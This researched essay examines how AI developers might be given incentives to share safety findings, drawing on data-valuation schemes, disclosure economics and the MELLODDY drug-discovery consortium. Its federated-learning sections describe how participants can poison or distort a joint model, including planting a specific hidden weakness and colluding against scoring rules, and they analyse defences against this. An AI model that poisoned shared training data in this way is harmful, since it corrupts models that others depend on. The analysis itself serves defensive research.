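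Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show that under the Shapley value and related rules, small and defensible changes in how value is measured can shift a lot of credit from some contributors to others. Scorers have no principled way to choose among the defensible measures, and a dishonest scorer can search with little effort for one that favours its friends. Some of the choices are easy to miss. In one of their examples, an analyst fits a model with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The method doesn't work on any group with fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to make up a value for such groups, and that value affects everyone's credit. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) describes a similar problem with two standard measures of a classifier's performance. Neither is better in general, but switching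 between them can change how the data points rank.

The designers of such schemes decide how much weight each aspect of a contribution gets. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for forecasting passenger numbers on China's high-speed railways. Participants earn credit based on how well their data predict rare events and on the data's diversity, quality and timeliness. Letting designers set the weights is reasonable when the participants are railway departments with a common goal. Rival AI developers would argue over the weights, because a developer whose models are prone to one kind of failure gains if that kind counts for little.

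Letting participants score each other does not solve this. To deal with participants that inflate their own scores, Anada and colleagues have a coordinator correct any score that is far out of line with the others. This works only if most participants are honest. It also assumes that their scores should roughly agree, but the same jailbreak may be trivial for one developer and serious for another.

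### Rewards in models instead of money

Credit has to buy something. Paying in money means that someone has to supply it, and competitors may not agree on how much. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, pay each participant with a trained model instead, and give better models to those with more credit. Models are non-rival, so one participant's reward doesn't reduce another's. The value of participant *i*'s model is

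*r*ᵢ = (*φ*ᵢ / *φ*\*)^*ρ* × *v*(*N*),

where *φ*\* is the largest credit that anyone earned and *v*(*N*) is the value of the whole pool. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, determines how closely rewards follow credit. At 1 they are proportional to it, and at 0 everyone gets everything.

Applied to the five failures, with the reward measured in failures, the formula gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
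| Known without joining | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward at *ρ* = 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Reward at *ρ* = 0.7 | 5 | 3.08 | 1.43 |
| Reward at *ρ* = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Strictly proportional rewards fail here because B already knows three failures and has no reason to join for a reward worth 2.5. The same is true of C. Each participant does at least as well as it would alone only if *ρ* is below about 0.74. Sim and colleagues give a formula for this limit, and suggest that participants agree on a lower *ρ* if they want to raise their total benefit. A gets all five failures whatever *ρ* is, so they call A altruistic only in the sense that it gains less than the others. But rival developers also care about how far ahead they are, and a lower *ρ* shrinks A's lead.

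The organiser produces a weaker model for one participant by adding random noise to everyone else's data before training that participant's copy. In tests on prediction tasks such as house values and the progression of diabetes, participants usually got better predictions than they could have produced alone, though around 15% of the time they did worse. The scheme assumes honest participants and a trusted organiser. It needs no common test, because Sim and colleagues measure how much a participant's data reduce uncertainty about the model. They think that getting everyone to agree on a test is often impossible. For example, one hospital may want accuracy for female patients and another for young ones.

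*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) keeps the reward formula but measures contributions differently. A participant that raises a group's value from 1 to 5 gets credit for a fivefold improvement instead of for adding 4. The paper proves that this version satisfies nearly the same fairness conditions, with two of them slightly weakened, so the conditions do not determine which version to use. Filter and colleagues argue that ratios can be fairer to small contributors, but in the example with five failures they are harsher, and at *ρ* = 1 B's reward falls from 2.5 to 1.88 and C's from 0.83 to 0.21. A big contributor gets the largest ratios when it joins a group with very little, as A does when it joins C.

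### Accuracy shaping

Sim and colleagues treat each participant's data as fixed. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) examines how much data participants will choose to produce once they know how the scheme rewards them.

Suppose that a model trained on *m* items of data has accuracy 1 − 2/√*m*, and that each item costs 0.001 to produce, in the same units as accuracy. A developer working alone chooses *m* to maximise

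1 − 2/√*m* − 0.001*m*.

One more item raises accuracy by about 1/*m*^(3/2), so the developer stops at *m* = 100, where this gain equals the item's cost of 0.001. Its accuracy is then 0.8 and its total cost is 0.1, for a net benefit of 0.7.

Suppose ten such developers pool their data and all receive the full model. If the pool holds *M* items, one more raises everyone's accuracy by 1/*M*^(3/2), but its producer bears the whole cost of 0.001. Adding an item therefore benefits its producer only until the pool reaches 100 items, so the ten developers together produce no more than one would have produced alone. One of them might produce all 100 while the other nine get an accuracy of 0.8 for free. If costs differ, only the developer with the lowest cost contributes. An extra item is worth ten times as much to the group as to its producer, and the best total for the group is 464 items.

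Accuracy shaping removes the free model. A developer that contributes up to 100 items gets a model trained only on its own data, since it would have produced those items anyway. For each item beyond 100, the organiser improves the developer's model by slightly more than 0.001, using the others' data, so it is always worth producing one more. This continues until the developer's model is as accurate as the whole pool allows. With ten developers, that happens when each has contributed *m* items and

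1 − 2/√(10*m*) = 0.8 + 0.001(*m* − 100).

The solution is about 261 items each, or 2,608 in total, and everyone receives a model with an accuracy of 0.96.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other scheme collects more data if participants are free to work alone and no money changes hands. They also show that the threat of a worse model is never carried out, because everyone contributes enough to get the best one. But each developer's net benefit is 0.96 − 0.26 = 0.70, the same as when it worked alone. All the gains go into a better model, which benefits its users. The developers would prefer to collect 464 items between them, which would leave each with a net benefit of 0.86. Accuracy shaping is therefore more likely to appeal to a regulator than to a club run by developers.

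The scheme can also help with problems too expensive for anyone to tackle alone. Ordinary pooling produces nothing in that case, but accuracy shaping can make the work worthwhile if there are enough participants. Producing nothing remains a stable outcome, however, so somebody has to contribute first. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the organiser contribute some data itself.

To set the rewards, the organiser has to know what an item costs each participant. Suppose it assumes 0.001 when one developer's true cost is 0.0012. Extra items then cost that developer more than they bring in, and it does best to produce 89 items and work alone. If the organiser cannot tell who has high costs, a low-cost developer can claim to have them and get the full model for less work. Karimireddy and colleagues propose asking less of participants that report high costs but giving them a worse model, so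 that a low-cost developer gains nothing by pretending. Participants whose costs really are high also get the worse model. An AI developer's cost of supplying a safety finding includes embarrassment and legal risk as well as testing time, and no organiser could check that figure.

Their model also treats every item as genuine and equally useful. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) relaxes the assumption that every item is genuine by checking the quality of each submission statistically. The worse a participant scores, the less of the others' data it receives, so under the paper's assumptions participants do best by submitting truthful data. The check compares each submission with what the others sent in, so it suits data from a common source. A report of an entirely new kind of failure would look unlike anything else in the pool, so it might score poorly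 even though its novelty makes it valuable.

### Safety findings as the reward

Rewarding participants with safety findings has the same defect as the equal-gain contract. A weak contributor's models stay exposed to known dangers, and the public bears much of the harm. In the example, C would learn nothing under a strictly proportional rule about the four failures it hadn't found. When the organiser doesn't know the participants' costs, accuracy shaping gives the least to developers for which finding failures is most expensive. Those are probably the ones with small safety teams, which most need the warnings.

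When costs are known, as the accuracy shaping model assumes, the penalty is only a threat and everyone receives everything in the end. In practice, those costs are not known. The threat is also hard to believe, because a developer would probably send a rival an urgent warning regardless of what the rival had contributed. The rival's accident could hurt every developer, and silence would be hard to defend afterwards. A rival that expects to be warned anyway has little reason to contribute.

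A club could instead send urgent warnings to everyone and ration only its other resources, such as evaluation suites, testing tools and unpublished research. This protects the public better and makes the threat to withhold them more believable, because refusing a rival a testing tool is less shocking than refusing it a warning. But it gives developers no new reason to supply urgent warnings, and a weak contributor without good tests may still miss failures.

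The alternative is to share every finding with every member and reward contributors with something else. Computing power is valuable to all AI developers, but somebody has to pay for it, and a company can use it to build more capable models as easily as to test them. Early access to another developer's model would help a contributor with its own safety tests, but it would also show the contributor what its rival can do. Public credit costs almost nothing, but it works only if customers see a long list of reported failures as a sign of competence, and it can tempt developers to pad the list.

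Rewards may also speed up the race between developers. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the developer is ahead and accelerate its own research. The most advanced developers lose the most if a rival accelerates, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding reports leads to more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. Over part of the model's range, doubling a developer's total benefit from warning doubles the number of warnings and quadruples how often the rival accelerates.

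In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk if the developer's only benefit from giving them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. With an outside reward, warnings may not reduce the risk. Ding finds that a reward lowers the risk only when the developer itself has little to lose from an accident, and that even then the reward should be capped. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one makes the rival less likely to accelerate after a public warning. The model doesn't specify the reward, but computing power could do more harm than money or credit because the rewarded developer could use it to accelerate too.

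There is no public record of AI developers rewarding one another for safety findings according to measured contribution. A company that offers a bug bounty pays for each finding, but it is buying information about its own product rather than rewarding a competitor for a warning. The two programmes from early 2026 that Ding mentions granted access on other grounds. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help defenders patch software in which an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities, and OpenAI expanded a "trusted access" programme for cybersecurity soon afterwards. Zhao and colleagues' railway system does base access to the shared model on a Shapley score, but its participants are stations and weather offices that don't compete for customers.

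## How a duty to disclose affects the willingness to test

A reporting mandate penalises silence instead of rewarding disclosure. But it covers only what a developer knows, so developers can avoid having to report flaws by not looking for them. Economists have studied this problem mainly in the sale of ordinary products, where sellers know more than buyers. Some of their earliest work suggested that no mandate is needed.

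### Why silence can be as damaging as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. If the box held, say, three apples, the seller would gain by announcing that it held at least three, so a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that it is empty. A buyer who hears "at least six" can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and discloses the exact number.

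The same reasoning applies to a group of developers. Suppose five have tested their models and privately know their safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average among the silent developers drops to 2, so the one with 3 publishes. The average is now 1.5, so the one with 2 publishes. Only the worst developer is left, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

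Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman and a buyer, provided the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that condenses hundreds of test results into a short report can likewise select the most favourable.

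Competition can also stop unravelling. Hotz describes markets in which better information makes customers more sensitive to price, so competing firms cut prices and earn less. Even the maker of a good product may then prefer not to disclose its quality. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009) finds that when disclosure is costly, two competing firms disclose less than they would as a cartel.

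### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that unravelling also fails if a silent firm might not have tested. Suppose there are ten developers. Five have the scores above, and five have not tested but would score 3 on average. If the developers with scores of 1 and 2 stay silent along with the untested ones, the average score among the seven silent developers is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or 2.57. Customers will pay that much for a silent developer's model, so the developers with scores of 1 and 2 gain by staying silent. The untested developers lose, because customers suspect them of hiding something.

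If nine in ten developers had tested, customers would pay a silent developer only 1.71, and the only tested developers to stay silent would be those with a score of 1. Unravelling therefore works better when most firms test and customers know it. An untested firm would like to prove that it has nothing to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor can certify that a firm hasn't tested. Customers know that large AI developers test their models, but they often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test. If a developer says nothing about sabotage, for example, it may have had a bad result or never run the test.

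### How a mandate can discourage testing

A mandate would stop developers with scores of 1 and 2 from hiding them, but it would also make testing less attractive. If silence is allowed, customers pay an untested developer 2.57. A tested developer gets its score or 2.57, whichever is higher, which averages 3.43, so the test is worth 0.86. Under an enforceable mandate, customers have no reason to suspect that an untested developer is hiding a low score, so they pay it 3. Tested developers also get 3 on average, so the test is worth nothing.

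Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that information about risk is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. In their full model, the information still has some value to the firm under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. If demand is linear, that value is half the information's value to society, so firms test too little.

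Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate gets every existing result to customers, while under voluntary disclosure firms test more but hide the bad results. The two rules have the same effect if firms must compensate customers for all harm, even when the firm wasn't careless, because customers then don't need to know the risk before buying. That would not hold for an AI accident too large for the developer to pay for.

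The model leaves out repairs, which are often a developer's main reason to test. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of finding a flaw. Knowing about the flaw is worth 6 to the developer because it can fix the flaw before it causes an accident. Disclosing the flaw costs 10 in penalties, lawsuits and lost business.

| Rule | Expected gain from testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silence allowed | 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8 | The developer tests and hides any flaw |
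| Disclosure compulsory | 0.3 × (6 − 10) − 1 = −2.2 | The developer does not test |
| Disclosure compulsory, with a safe harbour that cuts its cost to 2 | 0.3 × (6 − 2) − 1 = 0.2 | The developer tests and discloses any flaw |

Without a safe harbour, the mandate is worse than no mandate, because the developer doesn't test and the flaw stays in the product without even the developer knowing about it. The developer gains from testing only if its loss from disclosure is less than 2.67. If the test had only a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw, the limit would be 1, and the safe harbour in the table would be too weak to make testing worthwhile. A mandate is therefore most likely to discourage tests that seldom find anything, which may include tests for the most dangerous failures.

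The safe harbour also needs a penalty for concealment, because without one the developer gains 0.8 from testing if it hides any flaw and only 0.2 if it discloses it. If the authority discovers a hidden flaw a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 8 for the developer to choose disclosure. Without the safe harbour, no penalty for concealment leads to disclosure. The developer tests and hides any flaw if the expected penalty is below 2.67, and doesn't test if it is higher.

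### Requiring tests and setting their standard

The authority could require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly regulate how firms look for risks, but actual testing rules are narrow. US bicycle makers, for example, have to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. An AI regulator would need to know in advance which failures to look for, but new models may fail in new ways.

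A developer could also comply by choosing an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) shows that sellers tend to do this even when testing is voluntary. In the paper's model, buyers learn which test a seller took only if the seller discloses the result. Most sellers are likely to choose a simple pass/fail test, and they prefer a pass mark just high enough that passing earns them more than staying silent. In the example with ten developers, that mark is 3. Developers with scores of 3, 4 and 5 all pass, and customers pay each of them the average, 4. If a regulator raised the mark to 4, the developer with a score of 3 would stay silent and get 2.63, which is closer to what its AI model is worth.

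A higher standard also leads fewer firms to pay for tests. DeMarzo and colleagues count this as a benefit, because tests in their model only inform buyers. If tests also lead to repairs, fewer tests could mean more accidents, so a minimum standard for AI tests would work better alongside a duty to run them. The regulator would need enough expertise to tell a demanding test from an easy one, and would need to keep the test questions out of training data.

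### Penalties that do not punish testing

When an authority catches only some offenders, the usual remedy is to raise the fine to make up for those it misses. In another paper, Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter that causes $10,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of being caught. Imposing a fine costs the state $3,000. The best fine is then $23,000, twice the harm plus the cost of imposing the fine.

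Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) show in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that setting fines at the harm divided by the probability of detection can discourage firms from investigating themselves. An investigation makes detection more likely because it leaves behind documents and informed employees. Suppose a violation does harm of 100, and the authority detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not. With a fine of 333, the expected penalty is 100 for a firm that investigates but only 50 for one that doesn't. The brewer Coors found through its own review that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review.

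Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine the firm that didn't investigate 667, so that both kinds of firm expect to pay 100. As the authority usually cannot see who has investigated, they propose three substitutes:

- The fine could depend on how the authority detected the violation. Suppose it finds revealing documents in 70% of the cases where the firm had investigated and 20% of the others. A fine of one and a third times the harm when there are documents, and eight times the harm when there are none, makes both kinds of firm expect to pay 100. (Their text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the sums require one and a third.) The authority needs reliable statistics on how investigations affect detection.
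- The fine could depend on disclosure. A firm pays 100 for a violation it reports and 667 for one that the authority finds. A firm that investigates and hides the result expects to pay 200, so it reports. But the authority has to be able to check that reports are complete, because a firm may confess to minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones.
- The authority could add a fine for violations that the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. This punishes avoidable ignorance, but the authority has to know what the repair would have cost.

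Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that lower fines for firms that report also save the authority the cost of detection and let offenders pay a sure penalty instead of risking a larger one.

All these fines depend on an estimate of how likely detection is, and AI regulators have little data on which to base it. If detection is very unlikely, the required fine may also be more than a company can pay. For example, a flaw that causes $1 billion in harm and has a 1% chance of detection would require a $100 billion fine.

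Higher penalties can even reduce disclosure. In Dye (2017), *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller that hides an estimate of an asset's value may have to pay damages to the buyers. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of detection rises. This is likely because buyers who expect compensation for any deception will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing. A fine paid to the state would not give them that reassurance.

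### Safe harbours and confidentiality in practice

The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a safe harbour in 1995. A firm that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to repay what it gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

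Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Of the 600 disclosed violations in one EPA newsletter, 511 came from a single telephone company that had not told local authorities about its batteries. The EPA's proposed fines, before any reduction, also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious. The policy's exclusion of serious harm may explain part of the difference, but a safe harbour for AI developers with the same exclusion would leave out the findings that matter most.

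A safe harbour also has to be credible. The EPA's policy is a guideline for its own enforcement staff, so a firm cannot enforce the promise of a lower fine. A similar promise to AI developers would need legislation to protect them from private lawsuits as well.

Confidentiality is another way to make disclosure less damaging to a firm. Many US states grant a "privilege" that keeps a firm's environmental audits from being used as evidence against it. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it, because firms had less reason to prevent violations. The abstract of the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), repeats the findings on privilege and sweeping immunity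 but doesn't mention limited immunity. Privilege also deprives the regulator of evidence that would make its inspections more effective.

### Telling an authority and telling rivals

None of these remedies ensures that a rival learns anything. Even when unravelling works, it leads developers to publish what customers will pay for, such as a high score for resisting attacks, but a rival needs the attacks themselves. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm makes a different product, because the effect of one firm's disclosure on the others would be a "distracting issue" in their model. But that effect is the main reason for AI developers to share.

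Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI rules require developers to report incidents to public authorities, not to competitors. An authority could keep the reports to itself or publish summaries too general for a rival to use. It could also send rivals a detailed warning without naming the source, much as aviation schemes protect people who report mistakes.

Suppose that the disclosure cost of 10 in the earlier example consists of 5 in penalties and lawsuits, 3 in lost customers and 2 in what rivals gain. Immunity alone would leave a cost of 5, as would complete confidentiality alone, and that is still high enough to stop the developer from testing. With both, telling the authority costs nothing and the developer gains 0.8 by testing, but rivals learn nothing. If the authority then sends rivals an anonymous warning, disclosure costs 2 and the developer still gains 0.2 by testing.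 But with only a few developers, rivals may guess the source, and the developer could then lose customers.

Developers that receive warnings may do less testing of their own, as with security spending in Gordon and colleagues' model. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of learning of a flaw from a rival's report anyway. Its own test is then useful in only 80% of the cases in which the flaw exists, and its expected gain from testing falls from 0.2 to 0.3 × 0.8 × 4 − 1 = −0.04, so it stops testing and waits for warnings. If every developer does the same, there are no warnings to pass on, so a mandate to share findings with rivals may also need a duty to test.

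Rivals could instead test each other's products. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) observe in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that a firm has a reason to expose a competitor's violations if the regulator will then block that competitor's sales. They find that testing by the regulator crowds out testing by competitors and can reduce firms' efforts to comply. Relying on competitors works in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality, which roughly describes the leading AI developers. The regulator would need to verify accusations and have the power to stop sales. A developer would then learn about flaws that rivals found in its models, but those rivals would have no new reason to reveal flaws in their own.

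## Free-riding and false contributions in federated learning

A developer that receives a warning from a rival has to decide whether to believe it. Real exchanges provide little evidence of how often companies mislead their rivals, because those that do don't announce it. In federated learning, researchers can program some participants to cheat and then measure the damage to the joint model.

### Why a competitor would distort what it sends

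*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple kind of joint learning. Several companies hold measurements of the same unknown quantity, such as the average price that customers will pay for a taxi ride. Each company sends its own average to a server, which averages these numbers and returns the result. A company gains when its final estimate is accurate and also when its rivals' estimates are wrong.

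A company can cheat by adding random noise to the number it sends. It knows what it added, so it can subtract the noise from the result, leaving only its rivals with a worse estimate.

Suppose each of ten companies would have an average squared error of 1 if it used only its own data. Honest pooling cuts everyone's error to 0.10. If one company adds noise as large as the typical error in its own number, its rivals' error rises to 0.11. Hiding a random half of its records would do the same damage, so the model covers strategic withholding as well as lying. A free-rider that sends nothing does about as much harm, leaving the other nine companies with an error of 0.11. Lying can do far more harm, since noise three times as large raises the rivals' error to 0.19 and more noise raises it further.

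A company loses nothing by adding noise to the number it shares, so each company does best by adding as much as it can. Its rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but the company still gains by cheating as long as they give the shared result any weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which every company adds a limited amount of noise. At least one company would distort its number without limit, making the shared result useless.

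The result is less bleak if embarrassment keeps companies from sending absurd numbers. When the researchers cap the noise, every company adds the maximum and trusts the shared result less. In the example with ten companies, a cap equal to the typical error of one company's number leaves everyone with an error of 0.18, and a cap three times as high leaves everyone with 0.53. Both are better than working alone, but the higher cap loses about half the benefit of pooling.

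### Penalties that restore honesty

Dorner and colleagues propose that the server charge each company in proportion to the squared distance between its number and the average of all the numbers. The server divides each company's charge among the others. If *C* is the charge per unit of squared distance and *N* is the number of companies, honesty is an equilibrium when

*C* > 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1).

With ten companies, noise of size 1 raises each rival's error by 0.01 and costs the cheat a net 0.8*C*, so the cheat loses once *C* exceeds 0.0125. Honest companies also make payments because their data differ by chance, but on average they receive as much as they pay.

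Companies also have to prefer the scheme to working alone. With ten companies, each must value a reduction in its own error at least 0.12 times as much as an equal increase in its rivals' average error. With six, the number of members in the Frontier Model Forum, the minimum is 0.24. Most companies would probably meet this condition, since only those that care much more about hurting rivals than about improving their own product would fail it.

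The charge works only if money can make up for a competitive advantage. Where it cannot, the server could return a noisier result to any company whose number looks suspicious, an approach similar to accuracy shaping. But Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in their proof. A company that ignores the shared result loses nothing when the server adds noise to it, so it can distort its own number without limit. The corrected proof assumes that every company relies on the shared result at least a little. Receiving worse information in return would likewise not deter a developer that joined a safety exchange only to mislead its rivals.

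Collusion is another weakness. If five of the ten companies each add 1 to their numbers, the average moves by 0.5. Honest companies are then as far from the average as the colluders, so no company makes a net payment, but the honest companies' error rises from 0.10 to 0.35. Dorner and colleagues expect the scheme to withstand small groups of colluders, but they have not proved this, and they acknowledge that a large group could shift the average.

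They also warn that honest participants with unusual data may face large charges or decide not to join. A developer that reported a new kind of failure would have the same disadvantage here as under the statistical check on submissions described earlier.

### Tests on handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues tested the charges on two standard datasets. The first, FeMNIST, contains about 818,000 handwritten letters and digits from 3,597 people. They treated each writer as a competitor and trained a joint model to recognise the characters. At each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen writers sent updates. One-third of the writers could add noise, and their reward rose with the final model's errors. The second test used the same method to train a model to classify tweets as positive or negative.

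| | Handwriting (FeMNIST) | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when everyone was honest | 86% | 68% |
| Noise level added by one-third of writers | 9 | 5 |
| Resulting increase in the model's loss | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| Highest charge per unit of squared distance | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Most that 90% of honest writers paid at that charge | 0.006 | 0.034 |

The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. Dishonest writers gained by adding noise when there were no charges, but did best by adding almost none when the charges were large enough. On the handwriting data, a charge of 0.00005 was enough to make noise at level 9 unprofitable. Even at four times that level, the charges to most honest writers were less than a seventh of the damage the noise would have done. The charges had to be higher on the tweets, where smaller amounts of noise did more harm.

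The researchers also tried a common defence, in which the server takes the median of the updates instead of the mean, so that extreme values count for less. This reduced the damage from any given amount of noise, but the cheats could do as much harm as before by adding more. Charges still deterred them when the server used the median.

These tests measure what a particular lie would do and what it would cost. They cannot show how often companies would lie, because the researchers decided who cheated and how, and the writers were not competitors. Adding random noise is also a crude attack. A company could instead plant a specific weakness that leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, and a scheme that flags numbers far from the average might miss it. Dorner and colleagues note that earlier research on attackers who coordinate to do the most damage found a minimum error that depends on the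 proportion of attackers and that recruiting more honest participants does not remove.

### Scoring honesty by agreement

Another way to detect cheating is to compare participants' answers with one another. Suppose two companies inspect the same six images for defects and both report 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means a defect. Their answers match on every image. Comparing their answers on different images shows that they would match about half the time by chance. Subtracting this chance rate from the actual match rate gives a score of about 0.5. A company that skips the work and answers 1 every time would match the other company half the time in both comparisons and score zero.

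An older rule, correlated agreement, rewards any pair of answers that occurs more often than chance would predict. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues show in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) that a company can exploit this by reversing every answer. If the second company reports 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, its 0s always occur with the first company's 1s, so it still scores 0.5. In their experiment, one participant that reversed its updates made the joint model less accurate and still earned the full reward.

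Their own rule rewards only identical answers, so the company that reverses every answer scores −0.5. The rule also works when there are no labels to compare. A model update raises some of the model's parameters and lowers others, and the server can check how often two participants move the same parameter in the same direction.

Witt and colleagues tested this on language models that participants were adapting for general use, finance, medicine and programming. Honest participants scored highest in all four areas. Free-riders that sent empty or random updates scored about zero, and participants that reversed their updates scored well below zero. But a free-rider with a low score can still receive the joint model. The organiser would have to make access depend on the score, or find money for the rewards.

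The researchers also used their rule in a factory system that checks whether workers have installed components on circuit boards. Five participants shared 672 images, and the rule gave a lower reward to the participant with poor data. This shows that the method runs outside the laboratory, though the participants were not rivals trying to defeat it.

Collusion can defeat this rule too. Suppose honest participants answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. Under Witt and colleagues' formula, an honest participant's expected score is 0.32 when all its peers are honest, 0.19 when a fifth of them reverse their answers, zero when half do, and negative when more than half do. In a club of six with three colluders, each member would have two peers on its own side and three on the other, so honest members would score no better than colluders.

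Colluders can do even better by agreeing on random answers in advance. Witt and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this, because they assume that each participant's answer depends only on what that participant observed. If two members of a club of six used the same prepared list, each would score 0.10 without doing any work, and the honest members would score 0.19. If three did so, each would score 0.20 and the honest members 0.13. The leading AI developers are few enough for such an agreement to be practical.

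People may also start answering dishonestly without planning to. Dorner and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar scoring rule in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies, although honesty was also an equilibrium.

### MELLODDY: ten drug companies train a joint model

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained joint models in a project called MELLODDY, with funding from the European Union and the drug industry. The companies wanted to predict from a compound's chemical structure whether it would act on a particular protein or be toxic. Each had decades of test results, most of them trade secrets.

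*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies trained together without exchanging those results. Each company's model had two parts. The "trunk" turned a chemical structure into a general description of the compound, and the "head" used that description to predict the results of the company's own laboratory tests. The companies trained the trunk jointly, and each trained its own head in private. The compounds, the test results and the names of the proteins under study never left the company that owned them.

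Updates to the trunk could still reveal what a company was working on. An attacker with access to one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the company had tested a given compound. The companies therefore hid their updates by adding random numbers that cancelled out in the total. For example, two companies with updates of 5 and 3 can send 5 + 73 and 3 − 73, and the server learns only that the sum is 8. MELLODDY added another secret number, which all the companies knew but the server did not, so that the server could not read the total either.

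A company could still test whether somebody in the group had used a compound, but it could not tell who unless a company had just joined or left, when a change in the total would point to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts allow companies to join or leave only in groups. An outside firm audited the platform, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to its code. A shared ledger recorded each step. According to the Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A*, this meant that nobody had to trust a central operator not to alter the records.

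These protections make cheating harder to trace. Dorner and colleagues' charge requires the server to measure how far each company's update is from the average, and Witt and colleagues' score requires it to compare updates. MELLODDY's server could do neither. Oldenhof and colleagues acknowledge that encryption makes contributions harder to measure, and add that if companies calculated their own scores, somebody would have to verify the calculations.

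MELLODDY relied mainly on the companies' self-interest to prevent false contributions. Its risk analysis assumed that a company would not poison the joint model, because the company needed a good model too and could lose more accuracy than its rivals by tampering. The project did not test this assumption. The assumption fails in Dorner and colleagues' model, because a company that adds noise to its contribution can remove that noise from the result. The audited software probably made this difficult in MELLODDY, but a determined company could still have falsified its data before loading them.

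Free-riders also had something to lose, because the trunk is of little use without a head, and a company needs its own test results to train one. A company that left out the data for a test would also miss the chance to tune the trunk to that test. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that firms contribute all their data when they sell the jointly trained model. But the companies chose which tests to include, so they could have withheld the most sensitive ones. The EU's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, says that all ten put in "the better part" of their accumulated discovery data, but outsiders could not inspect what was missing.

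The platform also allowed something close to a reciprocity club. Some safety tests are commercial services that many drug companies buy, so the results need less secrecy. Companies could train a shared head for these tests, and only those that contributed data would receive the head.

### How much the drug companies gained

The project's main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the joint training covered more than 21 million compounds and 2.6 billion measurements. Every company's models improved, but the joint training typically closed only 4% of the gap to a perfect model in predicting whether a compound is active, and 2% in estimating how active it is.

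The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the improvements modest. It lists the companies' starting scores as 0.6 to 0.8 on the first task and 0.3 to 0.4 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A typical gain would therefore raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71, and one of 0.35 to about 0.36.

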